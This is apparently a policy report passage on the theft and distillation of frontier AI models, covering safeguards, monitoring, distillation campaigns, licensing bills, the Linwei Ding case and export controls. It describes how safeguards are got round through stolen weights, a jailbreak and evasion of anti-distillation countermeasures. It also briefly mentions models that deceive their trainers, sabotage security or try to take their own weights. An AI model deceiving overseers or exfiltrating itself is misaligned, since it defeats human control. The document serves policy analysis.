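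In Anthropic's tests of this layer, outside bug hunters spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method for using the model as if it had no safeguards, and didn't find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief first test. But these results apply only to the hosted service. Someone running Fable 5's stolen weights would have no classifiers to get past, and no requests would be handed over to Opus 4.8.

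A thief would also face fewer safeguards than any customer group Anthropic described. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for the Glasswing partners, and it planned to give selected biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still in place. All of these versions run on the same weights, so a stolen copy would have no classifiers for cyber, biology or chemistry.

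Selling one model to both approved users and the general public probably also puts the weights on more machines. Anthropic could serve a few hundred Glasswing partners from a fairly small number of servers, but a public product needs many more, and each group of servers that answers requests has to load the weights. The number of approved Mythos 5 users is therefore a poor guide to how many places a thief could steal it from. A developer could make theft of the public version less useful by training a separate public model without the dangerous skills, but it would have to pay for a second model.

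The shared design does help while the weights are secret, because Anthropic can lift a filter for a vetted laboratory, or tighten it for everyone, without retraining the model. It can also suspend all access at once, as it did for both models on 12 June, three days after the launch, because of a US government directive. If someone had already stolen the weights, the thief's copy would have kept working after the Glasswing partners lost access.

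### What monitoring catches

A dangerous project can consist of requests that each look harmless, so filtering them one at a time isn't enough. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests.

Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) describes Anthropic's threat report of 10 September on activity the company identified and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers seven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, fraud, conventional weapons and the misuse of biology. Monitoring let Anthropic ban and report the accounts in the biological cases.

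These cases can't show how many people want such help. Monitoring catches people who were willing to type their plans into a company's service, and a state weapons programme would probably be more careful. A ban also comes after the user has received some answers, so it can interrupt a project but not undo what the user learned.

Monitoring sometimes exposes people who never knew they were using the service. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers. One customer, whom Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with China's military, had asked whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Traffic forwarded by DeepSeek contained working login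 details for a Russian government database.

An intelligence agency would have good reason to run a stolen copy on its own computers, where it could ask secret questions without an American company reading them. The developer's business customers, by contrast, have to accept 30 days of data storage. Anthropic says it logs all human access to the stored data, deletes the data after that period in almost all cases, and doesn't train models on it.

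### Why a usage policy does not bind a thief

The usage policy that customers accept at sign-up is part of a contract. A contract generally imposes duties only on the people who agreed to it, a principle lawyers call privity. Someone who copies the weights from a server has not agreed to the policy, and neither has anyone who later gets the file from them.

An employee who steals the weights will usually have signed a confidentiality agreement, but that doesn't bind a buyer. Developers of open-weight models can attach a licence to the download, and some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A thief who takes a closed model hasn't accepted any licence. Laws against theft apply to people who signed nothing, but a prosecutor or a court has to enforce them, whereas a developer can enforce its usage policy itself.

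Enforcing a usage policy depends more on the provider's control of the servers than on the customer's promise to follow it. Like someone who steals the weights, a hijacker with a stolen API key never agreed to the policy, but the provider can end the hijacker's misuse by revoking the key.

Contracts are also weak against customers who accept the terms under false names. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms of service and its ban on access from China. Anthropic can close such accounts, but operators with thousands of them can open more.

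Public law offered little further help at the time. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official who oversaw export controls, told Fortune (2026) in June that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model". Some members of Congress wanted penalties that didn't depend on a contract. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a bill that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April. It would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models through improper queries and to consider sanctioning them. The bill would cover companies that never agreed to a developer's terms, but only if investigators could identify them.

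### Distillation campaigns

Those sanctions target distillation, which copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that do it covertly, against the provider's terms, to build a competing model.

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic described the largest such campaign it had found until then in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes from the letter. Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts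 between 22 April and 5 June. They concentrated on software engineering, long tasks and the reasoning that Claude uses when it acts as an agent. Spread over those 45 days, the traffic per account was small:

28.8 million exchanges ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day.

A busy programmer could easily send that many, so a daily limit on each account would hardly have slowed the campaign. Anthropic had to work out that the accounts belonged together.

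The September report gave larger figures. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. At the peak, the accounts made almost three million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. They all used the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. The shared instruction helped Anthropic attribute the accounts to a single campaign. Written-out reasoning is valuable for training because the new model can learn the steps as well as the answers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to fine-tune three versions of Qwen.

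The June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The June letter counted only 28.8 million exchanges, so it didn't include at least 122 million of the 151 million reported in September. Either Anthropic hadn't yet linked those exchanges to Alibaba, or they took place after 5 June. Identifying the campaign and closing accounts evidently didn't end it quickly.

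### The official accusations

The US government had already made similar accusations. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI* quotes an April memo in which White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also described "transfer stations", resellers that pass requests on to American models and hide the requests' origin.

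Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 early that year. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for a later update, but then the agencies have the dates wrong. The discrepancy doesn't show that the campaigns never happened, and Anthropic's figures come from its own records, but it is a reason not to treat every entry in the advisory as settled.

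On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* explains that these firms are data-labelling companies. The committees also examined American companies that use Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its flagship model on a Moonshot model. If the agencies are right about Moonshot, abilities taken from Claude or GPT may be reaching American customers through a product that the original developers' usage policies don't cover.

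The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a rival's model improved. Chinese laboratories also do their own research, and some of the exchanges weren't for training. For example, the agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its own software. The committees' phrase "much of" is therefore a judgement that the published traffic figures can't establish.

### How the accused companies replied

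Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter, Euronext reported, and it had not replied to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times either. Global Times quoted Tian Feng, who does not speak for Alibaba and is a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, he argued that distillation is a common way to compress models and that the accusations were meant to hold back China's technological progress, which he called "kick away the ladder" behaviour. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well, saying that it had trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

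Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. But the alleged use of fake accounts and hidden locations would still break Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic's own use of other people's work makes its complaint less sympathetic. Fortune (2026) noted in February that the company had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and music publishers are suing it for allegedly training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. Anthropic is defending the music cases on fair use grounds. Those suits concern copyright, while its complaint against the Chinese companies rests on its terms of service, so it could be right in one dispute and wrong in the other. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in new penalties. In the June letter it asked Congress to punish the laboratories responsible, help American companies share information about attacks, and close loopholes in the limits on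 chip sales.

### Defences that work through the API

Distillers' requests still reach the provider, so it can act against them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the CISA advisory, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum use. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks. They also recommend that companies share intelligence, since the campaigns spread their requests over several providers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts.

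The agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. A provider could limit reasoning depth, vary the style, or switch the account to a weaker model. Anthropic, by contrast, said at Fable 5's launch that it would tell users whenever Opus 4.8 took over. Secrecy makes the method more effective against distillers, but a customer who is wrongly suspected may rely on worse answers without knowing it. The agencies report that distillers test answer quality to detect such countermeasures, so they may notice sooner than an ordinary customer.

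The evidence on Fable 5's distillation safeguard is mixed. Anthropic said that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. But the agencies say Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Moonshot had announced K3 by 24 July, less than seven weeks after Fable 5's launch, so the data would have had to go into a late stage of training. Redirecting requests to Opus 4.8 also leaves that model exposed, and Zhipu extracted reasoning from it too.

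Even a physical limit on outgoing data, like the one in the level 5 draft, would not stop distillation. Suppose each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter had produced an answer of 1,000 tokens. That would be 28.8 billion tokens, or about 115 gigabytes of text. A connection slow enough to make copying a one-terabyte model take a year could carry all of it in 42 days. At Fable 5's list price of $50 per million tokens of output, the answers would cost

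28,800 million tokens × $50 per million = $1.44 million.

This is only a rough guide to the scale, because the length of the answers is an assumption and the operators were querying other models. Distillers also cut costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk.

### What distillation yields and what theft yields

For that money, a distiller gets only answers, and it still needs a capable model of its own to train on them and the computing power to do so. The resulting model is likely to be strongest in the skills the questions covered, which helps explain why the Alibaba-linked operators concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. A thief gets the whole model, including abilities nobody thought to ask about, and can use it as soon as he has enough chips.

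Distillation suits a company that wants a product. The company can choose the size of its new model, so the model can run on cheaper chips than the original needs. It can also sell or publish the new model more safely than stolen weights, which an investigator could identify by comparing them with the original. When the provider releases a better model, the company can distill that one by asking it new questions, while a thief would have to break in again.

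A stolen copy is more useful than a distilled one to someone who wants dangerous abilities. A distiller who asks Fable 5 about cyberattacks is supposed to get Opus 4.8's answers, while a thief can question the underlying model as often as he likes and has no account for Anthropic to close.

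## Licensing developers when others hold stolen copies

Unlike a usage policy, which a company sets for its customers, a licence would come from the government. Nobody could train a frontier model, or in some versions release one, without permission. An applicant would show an official body how it tests its models, protects their weights and reports accidents. The body could attach conditions, send inspectors and withdraw permission from a developer that broke them. Withdrawal is the strongest of these powers, because a developer that can't sell access to its models soon goes out of business. The body can't use it against someone with a stolen copy, who never applied for permission.

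### From the 2023 proposals to the 2026 bills

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to a regulator, and some way of enforcing the standards. Enforcement might include licences to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them. The paper listed theft among the ways that dangerous models could spread. In September, senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Licensed companies would have had to test their models before deployment and report incidents.

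Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to get a licence. A 2025 Senate bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation.

States have chosen measures weaker than licensing. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register from November 2026 but doesn't let the state refuse them. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, which stands out mainly for requiring independent outside audits, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

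The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would combine registration and audits at the federal level. A new under secretary of commerce would receive the registrations and incident reports, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. The official would also license the independent verifiers who check developers, rather than the developers themselves. The bill went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September.

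The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest to a true licence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that companies would need authorisation, which they could lose, to develop or distribute advanced models, and would need approval for each model before deploying it. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that developers would also have to open their digital and physical infrastructure to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Training and modification of advanced models would stop until the department had its staff and safety rules in place.

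Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban to be the Democrats' first priority when they take control of Congress, though Wilkins doubts whether moderates in the party will agree. President Trump, whose June order ruled out a licensing requirement, could also veto the bill.

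Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* describes a milder draft law that Anthropic circulated in October. It would let the government block dangerous deployments of the most powerful models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Any licensing law has to define who needs a licence. Most proposals base this on the computing power used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that lawmakers should base it on the company instead.

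They think training compute is a poor and worsening measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini was almost certainly below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and maths. Training compute is also hard to define. It is unclear whether repeated work counts twice when a failed run is restarted from an earlier point, or whether the computing used to produce artificial training data counts at all. Different states could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

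They also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might guard an important algorithm badly, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to catch such mistakes. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A drug maker's actions don't usually make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a bank's failures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

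Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on developing or training advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold would spare start-ups and let regulators focus their limited staff on a few firms. If a company split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, courts could use the methods they already apply in such cases, including treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose which duties the law should impose, but describe a range from simple disclosure to rules like those for nuclear power stations, which include a licence for each site, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff.

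A holder of stolen weights falls far outside this definition. Suppose a thief rents 750 advanced chips all year at $3 an hour each, a price assumed for the example:

750 chips × $3 per hour × 8,760 hours ≈ $19.7 million.

That is about a fiftieth of the threshold, and probably none of it counts, because the definition covers developing and training models, not running them. Fine-tuning the copy would count, but it costs far less than the original training did.

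A rule about models could in principle apply to the thief, since a stolen copy took as much computing to train as the original. Moving the trigger from the model to the company gives up that possibility. This matters less in practice because laws such as California's SB 53 put their duties on whoever trained the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would also work well for one buyer of stolen weights, a rival developer that already spends over $1 billion, because they suggest making covered companies disclose dangerous abilities in any model they are "training, storing, or deploying", including one they hadn't made.

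Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss stolen weights, but they raise a similar objection to their own proposal. If models well behind the frontier become dangerous and many people have them, regulating the largest companies won't be enough. They admit they "do not have any very good answer" to this. Strict rules on possessing or using powerful models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between rival states. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, a position close to Toner's.

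### The case of Linwei Ding

Other laws apply to people who steal from AI companies, whether or not anyone needs a licence. One example is the case of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. Senator Banks used it as his main example in October. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, but the charges didn't concern model weights.

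While still working for Google, Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem that he was at the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts in August because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. According to the judge's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the relevant period was May 2022 to April 2023, when Ding was copying the files. Prosecutors had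 used his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai as evidence, but he didn't apply until late 2023.

The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 and spend two years under supervision. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for a theft he called "systematic" and "brazen". The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing too.

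On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department said the incubator had given Zhisuan its first funding in return for a share of the company. MiraclePlus denied having invested and said the sanctions came without warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

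Ding now has a criminal record, his company has lost normal access to American finance, and other investors have a reason to ask founders where their technology came from. The sanctions also reached alleged backers who had not been convicted. But prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, about 11 months after the last copying they described at trial, and he was sentenced more than three years after that copying. If he had taken the weights of a model like Mythos Preview, rivals might have caught up with it before he was charged.

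A court can order a thief to surrender his copies, but nobody can be sure he has disclosed them all. Building a supercomputer from the documents Ding stole from Google would still have taken engineers, money and chips. Anyone with enough chips could have used stolen model weights immediately, even while the court was still considering Ding's intent.

### Which laws apply to three unlicensed holders

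Ding was an employee living in the United States, which made him unusually easy to prosecute. The table lists the main American laws that could apply to other holders of stolen weights.

| Law | What someone has to show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (criminal) | The person stole or knowingly received a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government | Up to 15 years in prison for each count |
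| Theft of trade secrets (criminal) | The person took the secret, or bought or kept it knowing that someone had stolen it | Up to 10 years for each count |
| Trade-secret misappropriation (civil) | The holder knew, or had reason to know, that the secret was stolen | Damages and an order to stop using it |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The person entered a computer without authorisation | Prison, or a civil claim in some cases |
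| Copyright | The developer owns a copyright in the weights | Uncertain, because the ownership is doubtful |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | A foreign person knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets | Sanctions, which can include frozen assets |

If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, economic espionage law would fit best, and the foreign government's role would be easier to prove than in Ding's case, provided that investigators could identify the officers. If the officers hacked in from abroad, prosecutors could also charge them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they would probably never stand trial unless they travelled to a country willing to hand them over. Sanctions could hurt a company that helped the service, such as a chip supplier or a start-up built on the stolen model, but they would have less effect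 on the spy agency itself, which has little need for American bank accounts. The main person within reach would be an insider who passed the weights on, and prosecutors would have to prove what that insider knew at the time, as in Ding's case.

A criminal group that broke in and stole the weights would be guilty of computer crime as well as theft, and one that bought the file knowing it was stolen would still be guilty of the trade-secret offence. The difficulty is again bringing the people to court. Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft*, a law firm's guide for multinationals, notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves or the people who benefit are overseas.

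Sanctions offer a partial substitute. The United States first used its 2022 intellectual property act in February 2026, against a Russian, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies accused of brokering secrets stolen from an American firm. The companies were his own, which does business as Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The stolen secrets were cyber tools, which makes the case the closest precedent for a trade in stolen weights. Sanctions work against brokers who can be identified and who use banks, but a gang that keeps its members anonymous and takes payment in cryptocurrency has much less to fear from them.

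An American software firm might buy a powerful stolen model from a reseller at a very low price and never ask who trained it. Computer-crime law is unlikely to apply, because the firm didn't break into any computer. Its managers would probably escape criminal trade-secret charges too, unless prosecutors could show that they knew about the theft or deliberately avoided finding out.

Civil law is stricter because "reason to know" that the weights were stolen is enough. Anyone offered a file labelled as a leading closed model has an obvious reason to be suspicious. A careful reseller would rename the model and fine-tune it a little, which would give the firm buying it a better excuse. That excuse would last only until the developer found out and sent a credible warning, because the firm would then have reason to know. If the firm kept using the weights, the developer could ask a court to make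 it stop. Sanctions under the 2022 act are aimed at foreigners, so they wouldn't apply to a domestic firm.

Copyright would be more convenient for the developer, because copying can infringe a copyright even if the copier didn't know the work was protected. But *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights are unlikely to qualify, since copyright requires a human author and a training process sets the numbers, though there is no settled precedent. Trade-secret law protects only secrets, so if the thief posts the weights online and thousands of people download them, a court may decide that there is no secret left for the later users to misuse. The thief would remain liable.

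All of these laws mainly protect the developer's property or computers. A judge can order the software firm to stop using a stolen model, but none of the laws would make the firm test the model for dangerous abilities, filter its answers or keep records during the case. A licence would impose that kind of duty, but the firm isn't required to hold one.

### Who carries the burden

The obvious objection to licensing is that it would burden only honest developers, who would pay for audits and wait for permission while a thief ran the same model without conditions. Every law has this problem to some extent, and countries still require driving licences even though car thieves ignore them. Whether the objection matters for AI depends on what a licence is supposed to prevent.

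A license can require a model to refuse dangerous requests, but that requirement stops working once a thief removes the refusals from a stolen copy. Defenders could still learn from mandatory tests what the copy can do. Other dangers arise inside the developer, such as a model that deceives the people training it or helps sabotage the company's security. Theft wouldn't remove these dangers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the leading companies would need special rules for them even if powerful copies were widespread.

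The timing of a licence matters as much as its content. A review before release has the same weakness as a government preview, since a thief who already has the weights doesn't wait for it. A review before training delays the thief too, because nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet. It doesn't delay a foreign laboratory training its own model, so it doesn't address competition between states. But someone mainly worried about theft should prefer a licence to train over a licence to release, even though many companies would find a release licence easier to accept.

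### A licence that requires security

Supporters of licensing can also reply that a licence could make theft less likely, which is the aim of Amodei's proposal to let regulators block insecure training runs. Anthropic's draft bill would require a "robust security program". A licence would also apply to every domestic developer, so a thief couldn't pick the one with the weakest voluntary policy.

Company-based regulation is well suited to preventing theft, although it does not cover the thief afterwards. An inspector who supervises the whole company can examine staff vetting and the handling of secret algorithms, as well as the servers that hold the weights. A rule that covered only models would not have covered Ding's files.

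If a theft could cost a developer its licence, however, its managers would have a reason not to look very hard for thefts and a stronger reason not to report them. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that laws that apply only to models with dangerous abilities would encourage developers not to investigate what their models can do. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by punishing developers more severely for late reporting and neglected defences than for the theft itself.

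Several bills would at least make the theft reportable. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines a "critical safety incident" to include any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal. Unlike California's law, it does not require that someone be hurt first. A Senate bill, S. 4656 (text on GovInfo), also counts attempts by a model to take its own weights.

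Inspection can also create new risks. The 2025 Senate bill would require developers to hand over weights and code on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department would then hold copies of models from several companies in one place.

Even a well-designed security condition works only before a theft. Withdrawing the licence afterwards would stop the developer from training its next model, and might be a fair punishment, but it would not affect the stolen copy.

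### A licence to run large models

A government could instead require a licence from anyone who runs a sufficiently powerful model, whether or not they made it. Thieves and buyers would then have the same duties as developers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go part of the way by prohibiting anyone from acquiring a superintelligent system as well as building one, but this wouldn't cover today's models. The new department could also order a potentially dangerous system disconnected or disabled, which would be useful against a stolen copy if officials knew where it was running.

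A running licence would require the software firm in the example to show where its model came from before using it, so failing to ask would no longer be an excuse. Prosecutors could show that the firm ran a model above the limit without permission, which would be easier than proving that its managers knew about a theft. The licence would help in the same way against a criminal group renting computers in the United States, particularly if cloud providers had to check for one. It would do almost nothing about an intelligence service using its own machines at home.

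Requiring permission to run a large model would burden everyone who does so lawfully. A university that downloaded Kimi K3 would need it, as would a hospital that kept a model on its own servers to protect patients' records. Criticism of a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, shows how such rules can spread. The bill would have regulated people who used AI in important decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a small business might have had to write an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media. Users would also have had to answer technical questions about systems they hadn't built.

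Lawmakers could require licences only for very large models, but they would need a threshold that an inspector could check. Nobody can determine training compute from a file of weights, and a thief isn't going to supply the records. File size is easier to measure, but a thief could distil the model into a smaller one that fell below the threshold and kept much of its ability.

A narrower rule might capture most of the benefit by requiring businesses that run models above a certain size only to keep proof of where the weights came from. The proof could be a public download page for an open model or a contract for a closed one. An honest hospital could gather this in an afternoon, but the software firm could produce it only if its reseller had forged a contract, which the developer could expose with one phone call.

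## Export controls on weights and on access to models

A duty to prove where a model came from would be new in American law, but export licensing can already apply to model weights. It seems better suited than developer licensing to dealing with theft, because export rules can follow a technology from one holder to the next. However, the system only works if someone applies for a licence.

### How an export licence works

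BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number, which helps determine where the item needs a licence. A company with a foreign buyer goes through four steps:

1. It finds the item's code and checks whether the destination, the buyer or the intended use triggers a licence requirement.
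2. It looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for sales that meet certain conditions.
3. If no exception applies, it sends BIS an application describing the item, the buyer and the use.
4. BIS consults other departments, such as Defense and State, and then approves the sale, attaches conditions or refuses.

Sending a controlled file abroad over the internet is an export. Passing the file on from one foreign country to another can also require a licence. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its US office is treated as exporting it to the engineer's home country, unless the engineer is a lawful permanent resident.

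BIS can also require a licence without using the list, by sending a company a private "is-informed" letter. The letter identifies the transactions that need a licence, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it published a broader rule.

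A thief won't apply for an export licence or a developer licence. If he copies controlled technology to a foreign server without a licence, he commits an export offence as well as theft. Prosecutors can then bring another charge, but that doesn't recover the file.

### The January 2025 control on weights

In its last week in office, the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created classification 4E091 for the weights of any closed-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporting them to any country required a licence, and the bureau would review every application under a presumption of denial.

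The rule was written with theft in mind. It states that malicious actors who obtained weights could copy them and send them anywhere instantly, and that a terrorist organisation might gain permanent access to everything a model could do. It describes some risk even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country. Because a single diversion could be so harmful, the rule was meant to have officials examine every application.

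BIS chose training compute as a rough measure of a model's ability and promised to consider better ones. It left out models below 10²⁶ operations because their weights were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so a control would have achieved little. It also left out published weights of any size, citing the economic and social benefits of open models. At the time, it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. The control covered some closed models made abroad, with BIS reasoning that their developers needed chips made with American technology.

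American developers sometimes store weights abroad to serve foreign customers better, so the rule included an exception. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could receive weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The exporter had to ensure that the recipient had specific security measures in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet those requirements, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. The regulatory text, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, also made it a warning sign for cloud companies if certain foreign customers wanted to rent computing power to train a model above the threshold.

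The rule put no new limits on using a model through an API. BIS aimed to control where the weights and the largest computing clusters were located, while letting people around the world keep using the models.

These security measures would have applied only to copies abroad. A developer that kept its weights in Virginia didn't need an export licence, so the rule didn't require it to meet any security standard, although a foreign hacker can reach servers in both Virginia and Frankfurt. The rule could have reduced the number of places to steal weights from by keeping them out of badly protected foreign data centres, but it would not have protected the main copies at home.

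### Rescinded or not enforced

Some sources say the government rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, while others say it only stopped enforcing the rule. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, explains why these accounts differ.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, Commerce published a press release that said it had "announced" a rescission in the web version and "initiated" one in the PDF. Commerce later told GAO that it had only started the process. It had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations and remained legally in effect. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

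The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the control on weights in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, after 18 months of not enforcing it. The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discusses chips and servers and doesn't mention a replacement for the control on weights.

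No company ever had to comply with 4E091, so there is no record of whether its security conditions would have prevented a theft.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an is-informed letter to impose export controls on two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June, three days after launching the models. It required a licence before Anthropic could export either model or give any foreign person access to it, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

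The trigger was a jailbreak, and nobody had reported a theft. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried to get the company to pause the release.

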